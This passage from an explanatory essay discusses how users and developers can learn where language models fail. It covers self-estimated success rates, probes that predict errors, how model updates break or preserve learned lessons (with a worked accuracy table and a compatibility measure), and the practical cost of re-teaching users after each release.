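If developers can't list in advance where a model fails, the model could estimate its chance of success on each question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and then had them attempt the tasks. The models were tested without reasoning first, since a reasoning model could solve the task before estimating its chances. All of the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. A user who took the estimates at face value would trust the model too much, but a developer could use them to rank questions by risk and check the ranking against actual results to decide when to warn users.

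*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models' ratings of their own ability at a whole type of task were comparatively unreliable. On individual cases, however, models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so a program could withhold answers with middling probabilities. These probabilities often needed further processing to be informative.

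*LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a way to predict a model's errors without asking the model. The researchers trained simple programs to read a model's internal activity after it had received a question but before it had written anything, and to predict whether its answer would be right. They used the predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

These methods replace some of the user's learning with a program. The last one requires access to a model's internal activity, which usually only the developer or someone running an open model has. The methods also need questions with known answers to learn from, and this study covered only mathematics and programming. Sending questions to different models would make it harder to teach users about any one of them, because users might not know which model had answered.

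### When an update makes a lesson wrong

What users learn about a model's errors stays accurate only as long as the model keeps making errors in the same places. In the example of the invented AI, a person who is right on 70% of cases and overrules the AI only in its failure region reaches 88.75% accuracy. The table shows the effects of three different updates. The first raises the AI's accuracy in the failure region from 35% to 55%. The second repairs the region completely but creates a new one of the same size, where accuracy falls from 95% to 55%. The third repairs the original region without creating a new one.

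| | Before | Region partly repaired | Region moves | Region disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Person who always accepts the AI's answer | 80% | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Person who still follows the old lesson | 88.75% | 88.75% | 78.75% | 88.75% |
| Person who has learned the new pattern | – | 88.75% | 88.75% | 95% |

When the region moves, the AI becomes five points more accurate, but the person who learned the old lesson becomes ten points less accurate and does worse than someone who was never taught. When the region disappears, the lesson lowers the person's accuracy by 6.25 points, because they keep overruling an AI that is now right 95% of the time.

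Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in another paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measured how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example, the update that moves the region loses at least 10 of the old version's 80 right answers per hundred, so its compatibility is at most 87.5%. Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on data about criminal reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They proposed a training method that penalizes new errors, which makes updates more compatible but sometimes less accurate. In an experiment with people, incompatible updates hurt team performance even though the updated AI was more accurate.

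The measure counts only new errors, so an update that removes a failure region is rated perfectly compatible even though it leaves users with a rule that now does harm. This may be the more common problem with models that improve quickly. Users are unlikely to notice it by themselves, because someone who no longer asks a chatbot to do arithmetic won't see that it has become good at it.

#### How much failures shift between versions

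The evidence is mixed on whether lessons about a language model's failures still apply to newer versions. Stringham and colleagues found five groups of math problems worth teaching for GPT-3.5-turbo and only one for GPT-4o, so most lessons about the older model would have been out of date for users of the newer one. Huang and colleagues found that the failures of newer versions fell into narrower clusters in specialized fields. But Zhou and colleagues found that weaknesses on easy questions persisted from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on harder ones.

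Saban's results and the genetics study suggest that models from different developers also share many errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that patterns of success and failure were "remarkably consistent" across the models it tested. If these shared weaknesses come from the way all such models learn, lessons about them should last longer than lessons about one model's peculiarities. But errors that models share at one time may not persist in the next generation. To find out, researchers would have to test successive versions on the same questions and record which of the groups taught to users still had high error rates. They would also have to test the old lessons on people, because a small change in the error rate matters only if it changes whether the user or the model is more likely to be right.

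### Teaching again after every release

Stringham and colleagues argue that the discovery of failure patterns must be automatic to keep up with changing models and new tasks. But automation covers only part of the work.

1. Collect the new model's errors. MathCAMPS has 4,900 problems. With 15 wordings and three runs of each, a team would need 220,500 answers for every release, and would know only how the model does on school math. A weakness that the test questions don't touch can't be found.
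2. Find and describe the groups. MathCAMPS has on average 100 problems for each of its 49 teaching standards. If the model gets a third of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 24% and 43%. Some groups will therefore cross the threshold for teaching from one release to the next by chance. More wordings and runs would not solve this, because the number of different problems stays the same.
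3. Check the descriptions on new questions, and have someone read the cases in each group to catch faulty test questions.
4. Teach the users, who also have to unlearn the old rules.
5. Test whether the lesson works. The 20-person study by Stringham and colleagues cost $390 and took participants up to 75 minutes each. An experiment large enough to detect a three-point gain in team accuracy would need about 500 people, or $7,500 at the same payment of $15 each.

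The computing is probably the easiest part. Better models also make the second step harder. A model that gets 98% of the MathCAMPS problems right would leave about 98 errors spread over 49 standards, too few to reveal much of a pattern. Stringham and colleagues note that finding the rare failures of a highly accurate model may require a lower threshold for what counts as a weak group. A search like ProbeLLM's would find more errors to study, but it wouldn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

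A team could do less work by only checking whether existing lessons still hold. With ten taught groups and 100 stored questions for each, it could run all 1,000 questions on the new version on release day, and withdraw a lesson if the model now did better on that group than users do alone. This needs no new experiment with people, but it needs a record of how well users answer alone. It would protect users from outdated warnings but miss new failure regions, which are the greater danger in the table above.

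An organization that uses a language model for one purpose, such as answering questions about its own insurance policies, could do all of this. It knows roughly what its staff will ask, can collect questions with known answers, and may be able to decide when to switch to a new version. A member of the public who uses a chatbot for all kinds of tasks has none of these advantages.
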